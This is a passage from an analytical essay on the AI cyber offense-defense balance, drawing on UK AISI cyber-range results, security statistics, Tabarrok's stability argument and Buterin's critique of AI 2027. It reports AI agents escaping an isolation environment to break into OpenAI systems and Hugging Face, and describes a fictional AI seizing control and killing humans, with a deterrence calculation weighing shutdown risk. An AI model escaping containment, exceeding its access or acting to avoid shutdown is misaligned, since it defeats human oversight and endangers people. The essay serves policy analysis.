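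Montenegro himself names three defenses that a team can check: patches, passkeys, which resist phishing, and network segmentation, which stops someone who breaks into one part of a network from reaching the rest. A team can test whether a blocked path is in fact blocked. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *Defense in Depth, Rebuilt for Machine Speed*, recommend a similar shift, toward products that protect systems nobody can patch quickly. They wrote it for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which may profit from companies that sell such products. Still, their advice follows from the testing argument and makes Montenegro's claim about structure less bleak, since defenders can choose to rely on defenses they can test.

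### What the UK government measured

The best measurements of growth in offensive capability come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. AISI gives models tasks such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

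If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it is

horizon = starting horizon × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time, d, at 8 months, which is about 2.8-fold growth a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take 39 months at the slower rate and 23 months at the faster one.

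Two models then exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 did so at five of them. AISI said it couldn't tell whether this was a one-time jump or a new, faster trend.

These estimates are very uncertain for the best models. Six tasks are very few, AISI had timed human experts on only some of them, and the longest takes 12 hours, so the test can't show where the best models start to fail. AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which makes it possible to compare models but understates what an attacker with more money could do. Without the cap, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. The doubling time is more reliable than any single model's horizon. When AISI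 left out one model at a time from the data before Mythos Preview, the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data from METR, a nonprofit that runs similar tests on general software tasks, imply 4.2 months.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to break through in many steps. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step attack on one. Two years earlier, according to AISI, the best models could barely manage beginner-level tasks.

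| Range | Results | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, 32 steps | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts. Newer version: 6 of 10. GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 | Weak, and the attacker starts inside |
| Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview: 3 of 10. No model had finished it before | Weak, and the attacker starts inside |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra: every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol: none | Strong controls, but nobody responding |

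The improvement from 3 to 6 attempts could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much nearly one time in five. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

The Zero Energy result is the most important. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and a model solved it the first time AISI used the network. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

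### What the ranges leave out

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team and no AI system that could respond to an intrusion. AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most companies now use. A mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to carry out attacks.

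The lack of a security team could matter a great deal. If a team had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping an intruder at each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, the intruder would get through every step unnoticed about 19% of the time (0.95³²). The newer Mythos Preview, which finished 60% of the time with nobody watching, would then finish about 12% of the time. With a 10% chance at each step, it would finish about 2% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, and a fast attacker leaves less time to react, but small chances of detection add up over a long attack. AISI's tests so far provide no estimate of these chances.

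AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' skill, because a larger budget, better tools or a human guide might improve the results. But the findings don't show a minimum rate at which the models would succeed against a real company with people on duty. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar distinction, writing that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

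Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. This supports the skeptics' case, because many organizations have neither a capable security team nor Zero Energy's controls. He advised organizations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, but the typical organization in Verizon's data took weeks.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. OpenAI had been running the agents, which were based on unreleased models, in an environment meant to isolate them. They escaped and broke into some of OpenAI's own systems before reaching Hugging Face, where they obtained credentials and moved through internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI identified the models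 as its own on July 21.

The incident rules out one reassuring explanation of AISI's results, that AI agents succeed only in simulations. Hugging Face had real staff and systems, and no human attacker was directing the agents against it. The attack took place over a weekend, when fewer people are on duty, as one would expect from Ellis's argument.

The escape is weaker evidence that good defenses fail. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, Joshua Saxe, who started Meta's team for testing AI's cyber capabilities and recently cofounded a security company, said that the industry knew such an escape could happen and hadn't taken basic precautions. Agents had already escaped twice within OpenAI, and the company thought it had fixed the problem. By his account, Anthropic, Meta, AISI and Lahav's company, Irregular, had all had similar incidents in about the past year. If Saxe is right, the escape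 is better evidence of carelessness than of the limits of containment.

That doesn't support the optimists' case, though, because Lahav's claim is about the capacity to respond. An organization that knows what to do but doesn't do it lacks that capacity in the sense that matters during a transition. These organizations were also among the most technically skilled in the world, and a regional hospital is unlikely to be more careful.

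Hugging Face's response is better news for defenders. The company noticed the intrusion, found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to analyze more than 17,000 events from the attack. Montenegro treats the days of uncertainty about which model was responsible as an example of defense lagging behind, though a defender can shut out an intruder without identifying it. For d/acc, it matters more that Hugging Face could run a capable model that no AI company could take away.

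One incident can't show how often AI agents succeed in breaking into companies. When an agent fails, the company may not know about the attempt and has little reason to announce it, so nobody can say whether the agents of 2026 succeed against one company in two or one in a thousand.

The attackers were also unusual, since criminals didn't have OpenAI's unreleased models, but criminals may soon have something similar. According to Montenegro, AISI and its American counterpart found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months a year earlier. Open-weight models spread power, as Buterin wants, but they also leave defenders less time.

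### From capability to harm

Greater AI capability leads to more harm only if attackers use it, get past real defenses, and gain something from the break-in. In *Tipping the Scales*, a September 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Caleb Withers concluded that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, because software can watch billions of events around the clock and react at the speed of an automated attack. Attackers had gained most in phishing, where AI removed the spelling mistakes that used to give messages away. State-backed groups also used chatbots for research, translation and coding. Withers judged the practical effects of the newest models "largely incremental" on both sides.

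Withers spent more pages on the ways this could change. He explained that he did so because a reversal would matter so much, and not necessarily because the evidence for it was stronger. He discussed three:

- **Cost.** Ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run on one more computer, but the best AI models are expensive to run. A defender has to examine everything, while an attacker can concentrate on one weak spot.
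- **Full automation.** Sophisticated attacks have taken months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which is one reason that cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. AI that did all of this work could remove the delay.
- **Reliability.** An attacker whose AI fails 99 times in 100 may be satisfied with the one success. If a defensive AI handles 1,000 alerts a day and wrongly shuts something down in 1% of cases, it causes ten outages a day, and its owner will soon turn it off.

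The cost argument now looks weaker than it did, at least for small networks. If a thorough examination costs $168 per system, a company with 1,000 systems would pay $168,000 to check them all once, while an attacker might pay $168. But GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 attack covered a whole simulated network, so a small firm with access to the same model could attack its own network for about the same price and find out what needs fixing. Withers also noted that the price of any given level of capability had been falling at least tenfold a year. That makes broad scanning affordable for defenders, but also attacks affordable for more criminals.

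Evidence on automation has strengthened the skeptics' case. In September 2025 Withers called a fully autonomous hacker speculative. Fifteen months later AISI had watched two models get from an outside foothold to the most sensitive part of a protected network by themselves. AISI didn't test whether they could choose a worthwhile target, stay hidden for weeks, or do damage at a chosen moment, all of which a military would need.

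*Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, argues that AI automation helps defense more than offense because offense depends on creative deception. In a companion piece for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, *AI in Cyber Conflict*, the same scholar expects short-term openings for attackers but a long-term advantage for defenders, and argues that AI makes attacks more efficient but not more effective. An attacker can break into a power company, for example, without winning a concession from its government.

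The claim about creativity looks weaker after Zero Energy, where the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. The range had nobody to deceive, so it couldn't test deception. But an AI has already beaten champion debaters at changing people's minds by text, so assuming that deception will remain a human skill would be risky. The claim about effectiveness has held up better. Saxe pointed out that the "cyber Pearl Harbor" that experts have predicted since the early 2000s hasn't happened, and he too thought that AI had so far favored defenders.

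Attackers are using AI. Blaze Media's *A secret bot army is phishing, scamming, and sabotaging our lives* recounts a May 2026 report in which Google's threat researchers described industrial-scale use and what they believed was the first time AI had helped attackers exploit a previously unknown flaw. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Neither account shows that AI has increased the number of successful attacks or the damage per attack. Criminals who would have written their own exploits in 2024 may now use AI to write them faster. VulnCheck's count is evidence against such an increase, since attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws that people found with AI.

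### Has any skeptic measured defense the same way?

None of these skeptics compares the growth of offense and defense in the same units. AISI's horizons measure only attack tasks, and AISI doesn't claim that defense is falling behind. Montenegro cites a survey in which 55.9% of 933 security decision-makers said their organizations have rules for using AI but couldn't detect or contain a compromised AI agent. This is evidence of a weakness at one moment, not of a growing one. Ezra and Zhang write that patch times have barely changed, which is a measure of defensive growth. But patch times measure how fast organizations act, while the figures for offense measure what models can do in a laboratory.

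Whether offense appears to have grown faster than defense can depend on the units used. In DARPA's contest, the share of planted flaws that AI systems patched rose from 25% to 68% in a year, or 2.7 times. AISI's estimate that time horizons double every eight months implies growth of 2.8 times a year. These rates look similar but aren't comparable, because a share can't go above 100% and a time horizon has no upper limit.

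Skill at finding flaws also counts for both sides. When Mythos Preview gets better at it, AISI's measure of attack goes up, and so does the number of flaws that Mozilla can fix in Firefox. Withers recommended that evaluators estimate the net effect of such capabilities, and a cyber range is a good place to do it. Evaluators could put an AI defender in the network and vary which generation of AI each side has. The results might look like this, with invented numbers for how often the attacker succeeds:

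| | Last year's defensive AI | This year's defensive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's attacking AI | 30% | 10% |
| This year's attacking AI | 80% | 25% |

In this example, defensive technology has improved slightly more than offensive technology, since attacks succeed 25% of the time when both sides upgrade, down from 30%. But attacks on organizations that haven't upgraded succeed 80% of the time. Buterin would be right about the technology and Lahav about the transition. About 91% of organizations would have to adopt the new defense for the average success rate to return to 30%. At 60% adoption, the average would be 47%.

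This kind of test would also avoid the old dispute over whether computer networks favor attackers in the first place. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a review of the scholarly literature, found no consensus on that question and instead examined which way AI would push the balance. The table can show that direction whether the balance started at 30% or 3%.

AISI said in May that it planned to add active defenses to its ranges. The automatic protection in Zero Energy was a step in that direction, but the range had no one to respond, so its results still couldn't be used to fill in the right-hand column.

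### What would refute the skeptics

The claim that offense is improving faster would be wrong if AISI ran such a test with each new generation of models, giving both sides the latest AI, and found that attackers' success rate didn't rise. Lahav could still be right about the transition, because most organizations won't have the latest defenses. Refuting that part would take evidence that organizations with ordinary security weren't suffering more break-ins.

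Such evidence could arrive fairly soon. GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers in September 2026. If open-weight models are still four to seven months behind, criminals should have a freely available model with roughly its skill between January and April 2027. If the skeptics are right, successful break-ins will then rise noticeably during 2027, especially among small organizations without a security team. Insurers could check this by comparing claims from customers of similar size, and governments could check it at agencies that must report every intrusion. If such a model appears on schedule but the rate of successful break-ins hasn't risen by the end of 2028, the measured growth in offensive capability will have been real but a poor guide to harm.

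The testing argument could be proved wrong sooner. If it is right, AI will keep improving more slowly at detecting intruders than at breaking in. A developer could test this by training a model to detect intrusions in simulated networks, where the simulator records exactly what the intruder did and can score every alert. If the model then caught real intruders in networks it had never seen, without raising more false alarms than staff could handle, defenders would have the easy test that Montenegro thinks they lack.

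## The argument that the balance rarely changes

Buterin and Lahav disagree about which side AI will help and when, but both assume that a new technology can shift the balance greatly. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology, doubts this. He argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that the balance has survived every technological revolution so far, so the burden of proof is on people who expect AI to change it.

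His evidence comes from computers, war and biology. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-millionfold since the 1970s, yet no country has gained a decisive advantage in cyberspace, and ransomware doesn't threaten a large share of the internet economy. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, roughly in step with the economy and its move online. The share of people who died in war each year varied widely between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend, even as armies went from swords to airstrikes. Sequencing a human genome became about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable effect on biological attacks.

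Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. If attacking gets easier, each side gains in one role and loses in the other, so their relative power may hardly change. He expects AI to transform society much as the industrial revolution did, without letting small groups destroy whole countries. He admits that the pattern might break at some threshold, but he wants strong evidence before he believes that it will.

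*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* agrees that the question is a crux in the debate over whether people could defend themselves against a misaligned AI.

### Castles, trenches and the death rate

Other readers objected that military history is full of large shifts. Cannon ended the advantage of castles. Machine guns and barbed wire favored defenders so strongly in the First World War that armies spent years in trenches, and tanks later helped attackers move again. According to a 2021 article from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, attacking first has often brought only a temporary advantage, particularly when technology and tactics combined to strengthen defense. Stephen Biddle, writing for Good Authority in 2022, put more weight on skill, determination and tactics than on the mix of weapons. His view supports Tabarrok's argument, since it implies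 that new weapons alone decide less than people expect.

Tabarrok's death rates can't settle the dispute, because they don't measure how hard it is to attack. About 1.4 million French soldiers died in the First World War, when defenders had the advantage. In 1940 German attackers overran France in six weeks, and fewer than 100,000 French soldiers died. Easier conquest can mean fewer deaths, so the balance could shift a lot while death rates stay flat.

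His other data have similar problems. Military budgets measure defenders' effort, not their success. National averages are also a poor measure of the harm one person can do, and someone with a rapid-fire gun can kill far more people in a few minutes than someone with a musket could. This matters for biological weapons, where the worry is mostly about small groups.

A better argument for stability is that people adapt. Accurate rifles made it much easier to shoot a president from a distance, so the Secret Service bought armored cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than the ship. By this reasoning, forecasts that assume defenders won't change their behavior give only an upper bound on the damage.

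Adaptation by defenders explains why outcomes stay stable even when the balance moves. The president's guards, for example, now have to spend far more for the same safety. Adaptation works best when the defender would bear the whole loss and can afford the countermeasure. A small water utility often can't afford it, and vaccines raise Nielsen's question of who pays. Adaptation also takes time, and while a navy can learn from losing one ship, people may not get a second chance after an engineered plague.

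### A delay that AI can't shorten

Even if AI speeds up attackers and defenders equally, attackers gain when part of the defense still runs at human speed, such as a manager's approval or the wait for a night when a hospital can restart its computers.

Suppose an attacker needs 60 days to build an exploit for a newly disclosed flaw. The defender needs 30 days of technical work plus 10 days of waiting for people, so the fix is in place 20 days before the exploit. AI then makes all the technical work on both sides s times as fast, but the wait stays at 10 days. The time during which the attacker can get in is

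gap = (10 + 30/s) − 60/s = 10 − 30/s

A negative gap means that the defender finishes first.

| Speedup on both sides | Exploit ready | Fix installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 60 | Day 40 | 0 |
| 3 times | Day 20 | Day 20 | 0 |
| 10 times | Day 6 | Day 13 | 7 |
| 100 times | Day 0.6 | Day 10.3 | 9.7 |

If the same AI speeds up both sides more than threefold, the defender loses a race it used to win. Without the 10-day wait, the defender would win at any speedup.

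An organization that is already late in fixing flaws gets a different result. *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (2025), by Jason Healey, who studies cyber conflict at Columbia University, and Tarang Jain, cites Google's finding that the time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to five in 2023. It also cites the testing company Cobalt, which found that the median time to fix a serious flaw fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 in 2024. The companies measured different flaws, so subtracting one time from the other is only illustrative, but the gap between exploitation and repair would have shrunk from 49 days to 32 even though attackers sped up about 13-fold and defenders only threefold.

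If 10 of the 37 days are fixed waits and AI makes everything else ten times as fast for both attackers and defenders, the gap falls again, to about 12 days. If AI also triples the number of flaws, total exposure is slightly higher than before. The fixed delay therefore mainly hurts organizations that used to patch in time, while slow ones may gain if they adopt the tools.

Equal effort can also help attackers when neither side faces delays. Suppose both sides independently search the same share of a program, and defenders fix whatever they find. If each searches 1% of the program, the chance that the attacker finds a given flaw and the defender misses it is about 1%. That chance is 9% if each searches 10%, 25% at 50%, and zero at 100%. AI that improves both searches equally would therefore favor attackers at first and defenders later. Lahav emphasizes the early advantage for attackers, and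 Buterin emphasizes the later one for defenders.

### Is there a balance to measure?

*You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance*, a post on the blog The Course Correct, raises the opposite doubt, arguing that the biggest misconception about the balance is that there is only one. It defines the balance as the attacker's cost divided by the defender's cost for one attack with one aim. In its example, the ratio is 3 if Countryland wants to take half of its mountainous neighbor, Nationplace. If Countryland wants all of Nationplace, the ratio falls to 1, because Nationplace's small population can't cover the whole territory. If Nationplace attacks instead, the ratio is 1/6, because Countryland is hard to defend.

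When either country might strike first, the author multiplies the ratios for the two directions, which here gives 3 × 1/6 = 1/2. A result below 1 means both countries are better at attacking than at defending, relative to each other. Countryland then builds walls, which raise the second ratio from 1/6 to 1 and the product to 3, so both countries should now prefer defense.

But a third country, Stateground, has secretly stockpiled contagious pathogens. It never used them because it feared that the disease would spread back across the border. Countryland's walls, built against another enemy, reduce that danger.

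The author concedes that the problem may disappear if enough people still cross the border. The example also depends on Stateground caring about its own population, unlike a terrorist who wants to kill everyone. The author accepts that it makes sense to treat everyone else as the defender against lone terrorists, so Buterin's approach remains more straightforward in that case.

The objection is more serious for governments, because a state that vaccinated only its own people could release a virus at less risk to itself. A vaccine that anyone can make, like the one PopVax has promised to publish, would protect the intended victims too. The objection is strongest against defenses that one country keeps to itself, and Buterin's insistence on spreading power partly answers it. The author wants more attention to alliances and to institutions that investigate threats, which d/acc's proponents have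 discussed much less than technology.

The two doubts also conflict. If there is no single balance, Tabarrok can't show that it has been stable, and Buterin can't show that it favors defense overall. Each particular balance can still be measured, but a cost ratio leaves out how much each side can afford, and a rich attacker may be willing to spend three times as much as the defender.

Biology shows why a low number of attacks is hard to interpret. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* cites an August 2025 RAND report in which Casey Aveggio and colleagues concluded that biology currently favors the attacker. Yet attacks are rare. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed people with decades of laboratory experience, who said that biological weapons are difficult to make. Biology can favor the attacker even though attacks are rare if making a weapon is hard and stopping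 one is harder. In that case, cheap sequencing didn't cause attacks because it didn't remove the main obstacle to making a weapon, and the rarity of attacks shows little about the strength of defenses.

### The worm years

Computer security has a better-documented history of change. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, recalls January 2003, when the investment bank where he worked disconnected itself from the internet for a week. SQL Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer), had scanned more than 90% of the internet in under ten minutes. It carried no destructive code but did damage by flooding networks with traffic.

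Worms hit every few months because nearly all computers had the same flaws. Healey cites Tom Johansmeyer's estimate that worms caused more than $250 billion in losses from 1999 to 2004, in 2025 dollars, or about $42 billion a year. The strong security team at Healey's bank made little difference.

Then Microsoft, under pressure from customers and governments, took 8,500 employees off new Windows features and spent two months retraining them to write secure software. A security industry emerged and sold companies several layers of defense, partly in response to Chinese espionage. Professional criminals and spies became more active, and many relied on deception to stay hidden instead of on flaws that every computer shared. Ransomware gangs and some states continued to use widespread flaws.

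This history partly supports Tabarrok, because even in the years that Healey remembers as the worst, the worms' annual cost was well under 0.1% of world output. But attackers had a large advantage for several years, and it shrank because companies spent heavily to reduce it. A 50-year graph would smooth out those years and give no evidence that the next recovery will be as quick.

Healey expects the patching backlog to make the next few years resemble the worm years. He thinks a "great cleansing forest fire" could eventually leave software with its old flaws found and fixed. Until then, the main beneficiaries will be the best-funded organizations and those that big AI companies protect. He worries that most countries will depend on American or Chinese companies for their defense, and notes that the US government had recently shut down two of Anthropic's models for a short time. If he is right,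 defense could improve while power becomes more concentrated, which would meet only half of Buterin's test.

### Indicators that point both ways

Healey, Jain and Dab (2024), in *Is Defense Winning?*, quoted an early assessment that every known attempt by professional testers to break into computer systems had succeeded. Change since then has been hard to measure. Healey (2024), in *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Defensibility and Deterrence*, partly blamed officials for never setting a clear goal to measure progress against. Schneier, in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, admitted that he could give only a "hand-wavy" answer when people asked who was winning, and welcomed Healey and Jain's attempt to do better.

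Healey and Jain sorted existing statistics into measures of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and asked how each would change if defenders were gaining. Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, used the same framework in its 2026 update on software.

| Indicator | Change | Favors |
|---|---|---|
| Time before an organization detects an intruder | Over 400 days in 2011, about 12 in 2025 | Defense |
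| Applications without a major flaw | 23% in 2010, 32% in 2020, 52% in 2025 | Defense |
| Median time to fix a serious flaw | 112 days in 2017, 37 in 2024 | Defense |
| Ransomware gangs' revenue | Down 35% in 2024 | Defense |
| Time from disclosure to exploitation | 63 days in 2018, 5 in 2023 | Disputed |
| Previously unknown flaws that attackers use each year | About 30 up to 2020, about 85 since | Disputed |
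| Applications with known flaws left open for over a year | Up from 42% to 49% | Offense |
| Incidents that companies report each quarter | Up 6.5-fold since 2008 | Offense |
| Median loss per incident | Up 15-fold since 2008 | Offense |

Losses have mostly grown even though software and detection have mostly improved. More companies are online and more of them may report incidents, which could explain part of the growth. Harm has also shifted toward small businesses, which are twice as likely to suffer an incident as in 2008, while companies with over $1 billion in revenue are a third less likely.

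In 2025 Healey and Jain counted faster exploitation as good news, because quicker patching might be forcing attackers to hurry. But in 2026 Healey cited a fall in the time to exploitation, from ten months to three hours, as a sign of danger. The cost of an exploit could show which interpretation is right. If attackers are hurrying because defenses are better, exploits should be getting more expensive, and Healey and Jain did report rising prices for unknown flaws. But Healey's 2026 article also cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview produced eight exploits from known flaws for well under $20,000. The optimistic interpretation was reasonable for 2018 to 2023 but looks weaker now.

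Healey also compares the three hours with an average of 243 days to patch, but this comparison is shaky. Aspen Digital reports 243 days as the half-life of security bugs in data from Veracode, a software-scanning company, so half the bugs remain after that time. Many of those bugs are in companies' own code and may never attract an attacker.

AI could also add flaws to software. According to Aspen Digital, Veracode tested 100 language models and found that they introduced a vulnerability in 45% of coding tasks on average, though the newest reasoning models did so in only 30%. Companies that use these models to write much more code may have more flaws to fix, even if each piece of code is safer than before.

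### What defenders can choose

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University counted nine established reasons to think that attackers have the advantage and nine to think that defenders do. For example, attackers need only one success and choose when to strike, while defenders design their own networks and can watch everything on them. He also examined 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict and identified 44 likely effects of AI. Some favor attackers, some favor defenders, and others could go either way, so he concluded that there is no single answer to which side AI helps more.

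One of his arguments for defense, which has received little attention, is that a defender can run the largest model it can afford on its own network. An intruder on that network has to use a small model or send data to an outside computer, and either may reveal the intrusion. Defenders lose this advantage when attackers use their own machines to search public software for flaws.

Several of the factors Lohn examined depend on decisions that governments, companies and defenders can make:

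- **Access to models.** Providers can refuse dangerous customers, and even rival governments might agree to keep terrorists out. This works only while few organizations have capable models.
- **Accepted risk.** Officials can keep paper ballots, manual controls and offline backups, or decide not to offer a service that they can't protect.
- **Speed.** Defenders can make a computer wait for human approval before it deletes or encrypts many files. A fixed delay then works against the attacker, as it did against the defender in the earlier example, though it won't stop anyone from reading the files.
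- **Patch testing.** Lohn expects AI to help more by checking whether a patch will break something than by writing it faster, because installing patches usually takes longer than writing them.

Other factors are harder to change. Attackers will still choose their targets and goals, and no law can remove the flaws in hardware already installed. But Lohn's analysis weakens the case for treating the balance as fixed, because much of the balance depends on what defenders decide to build and how much inconvenience they accept.

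### Can worms predict AI agents?

Even if Tabarrok's data are right, they are less reassuring than he thinks. A standard rule estimates the chance of something that hasn't happened in n tries as 1/(n + 2). If none of the last five technological revolutions upset the balance, the chance that the next one will is one in seven. If none of the last ten did, it is one in 12. "Rarely" is a fair description of those odds, but they are too high to ignore when the outcome might be a catastrophe.

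The rule also assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, and in one way AI agents do. As Lohn points out, autonomous attacks are almost as old as cyber conflict, and no human directed the Slammer worm from one computer to the next. Speed and independence alone therefore don't make AI agents unprecedented. But every copy of a worm uses the same few methods of attack, so one patch can stop it everywhere. An AI agent may find a different flaw in each network, so fixing the flaw it used against one victim may not protect the next.

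Biddle's point about skill also becomes less reassuring because AI agents supply skill directly, and anyone with enough computers can copy it. If skill and tactics have mattered more than weapons, armies with new equipment needed years to learn to use it, and defenders had the same years to adapt. Tabarrok's explanation that attackers are also defenders fits countries well, but a terrorist, or an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control, has much less to protect.

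Tabarrok's record is good evidence against predictions based only on how impressive a technology looks, but it is weak evidence about agents that find new flaws by themselves, because almost all of the period it covers predates them. This limitation does not prove that AI will upset the balance.

### How bad would it have to get?

A year or two of heavy losses wouldn't refute Tabarrok, since the heavy losses of the worm years also ended. The claim of stability would fail for cybersecurity if losses from widespread software flaws rose to several times the worm years' share of world output and stayed there into the early 2030s despite much higher spending on defense. The worm years' share would be very roughly $75 billion a year today.

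If a small group used AI to make a pathogen that killed millions of people, that one event could outweigh a long record of few attacks. Repeating the novice laboratory trial with newer models might give an earlier warning, if AI clearly helped the novices.

The claim could also prove wrong if defense did unusually well. Aspen Digital proposes cutting the share of software with critical flaws from about 50% to 25% in five years and 5% in ten. If developers met those targets and break-ins fell to a small fraction of today's level at small and large firms alike, Buterin would be right rather than Tabarrok.

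## Would defenses hold against superintelligence? AI 2027 and Plan C

Tabarrok and Healey draw their evidence from human attackers and from programs far simpler than today's AI. Buterin has twice argued publicly with Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, about whether defenses could hold against an opponent much more intelligent than any person. In July 2025 he criticized a scenario that Alexander had helped write, and in November 2026 he criticized Alexander's advice on how people who fear AI should treat the companies building it.

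### How AI 2027 ends

In April 2025 Alexander, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story they described as their best guess about the next five years. In the story, an American company builds superhuman AI in 2027. By 2030 either the world is close to utopia, at least for Americans, or everyone is dead. The outcome depends on whether the United States slows down at a critical moment to make sure people can follow the AI's reasoning.

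In the bad ending of AI 2027, the leading American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1, which eventually controls the world. For about three months in 2030 it covers prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels, until the remaining humans get in its way. It then releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone without symptoms, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few survivors.

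In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin accepted most of this for the sake of argument, although he expected superhuman AI to come later than 2027. He objected that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's economy and defenses barely change. The scenario includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029, and he found it implausible that a year later people would still lack a wearable device that makes and injects treatments for any new infection.

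Buterin claimed that people can influence how easily the leading AI could kill everyone, and that AI 2027 had treated this as settled. He didn't claim that people would win such a war.

### A plague without symptoms

Buterin's most detailed reply concerns the plague. He estimated that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, that people could cut it threefold by staying home if they learned immediately that they were infected, and that even a crude boost to the immune system in the lungs and throat could cut it 1.5-fold. Together, these measures would cut the spread 18-fold. In the plague he had described to Wiblin, each patient infects 18 others, so the measures would reduce that number to one, just enough to stop the plague from growing.

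Buterin's figure for air is the weakest, since it far exceeds both his earlier guess and the results of the care-home trials. If clean air cut transmission by only 9%, in line with those trials, the three measures together would cut it about fivefold, and each case of that plague would still cause between three and four more. But the trials tested equipment that a care home can buy today, while Buterin was describing what people could install in a world with nanobots.

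He also proposed machines that continuously read the genetic sequences of viruses in the environment. Ordinary PCR tests find only viruses that someone already knows to look for. Suppose an attacker infects 1,000 people in a city of 10 million and the number triples every week. Everyone would be infected in a little over eight weeks. If the machines raise an alarm when one person in 1,000 has the virus, the alarm comes after about two weeks, with about six weeks left to respond. That is long enough to hand out stockpiled masks, but no country has ever developed a new vaccine and given it to its whole population in six weeks.

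Buterin argued that defenses don't have to work perfectly, because an AI that already has a powerful position won't risk that position on an attack that may partly fail. For example, if the AI controls 80% of the world's resources, would get the rest by winning, and would lose everything by failing, it gains from attacking only if its chance of success is above 80%. Defenses that cut that chance from 99% to 75% would deter it. But if waiting carries a 50% chance that people will shut the AI down, waiting is worth only 40% of the world's resources, and the AI would attack at any chance of success above 40%. Deterrence therefore works best against an AI that faces little risk of being shut down. Consensus-1 is such an AI, which strengthens Buterin's argument against this particular scenario.

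He conceded that these measures don't cover two weapons that appear in the scenario from 2029: mosquito-sized killer drones and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognize). He thought that neither could produce a sudden victory and that it was clearer how to defend against them, but he didn't describe the defenses.

### Keeping the defenses switched on

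Filters and sensors don't help if Consensus-1 can turn them off. Buterin wrote that they would work only if many separate local authorities ran them and the AI could neither hack them all at once nor persuade people to stop defending themselves. He thought the first condition might or might not be met, depending on whether governments all rely on a single supplier such as Palantir or build some of their own systems with open-source technology.

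He expected defenders to win at hacking eventually, because if everyone has excellent bug-finding AI, developers will find the flaws in their code before they release it. He supported this with a chart of falling bug rates in carefully written code, but the chart came from a survey by an AI research tool and is weak evidence. He conceded that he was more optimistic than most experts, and that an attacker with sole access to such a bug finder would find many flaws at first. He also accepted that some flaws would remain because human intentions are complicated, but said this doesn't apply to whether an attacker can take over "the thing keeping us alive". That was too confident, because the software that runs a hospital or a power grid is full of complicated intentions, and he has since written at length about how easily people prove the wrong thing when they verify software.

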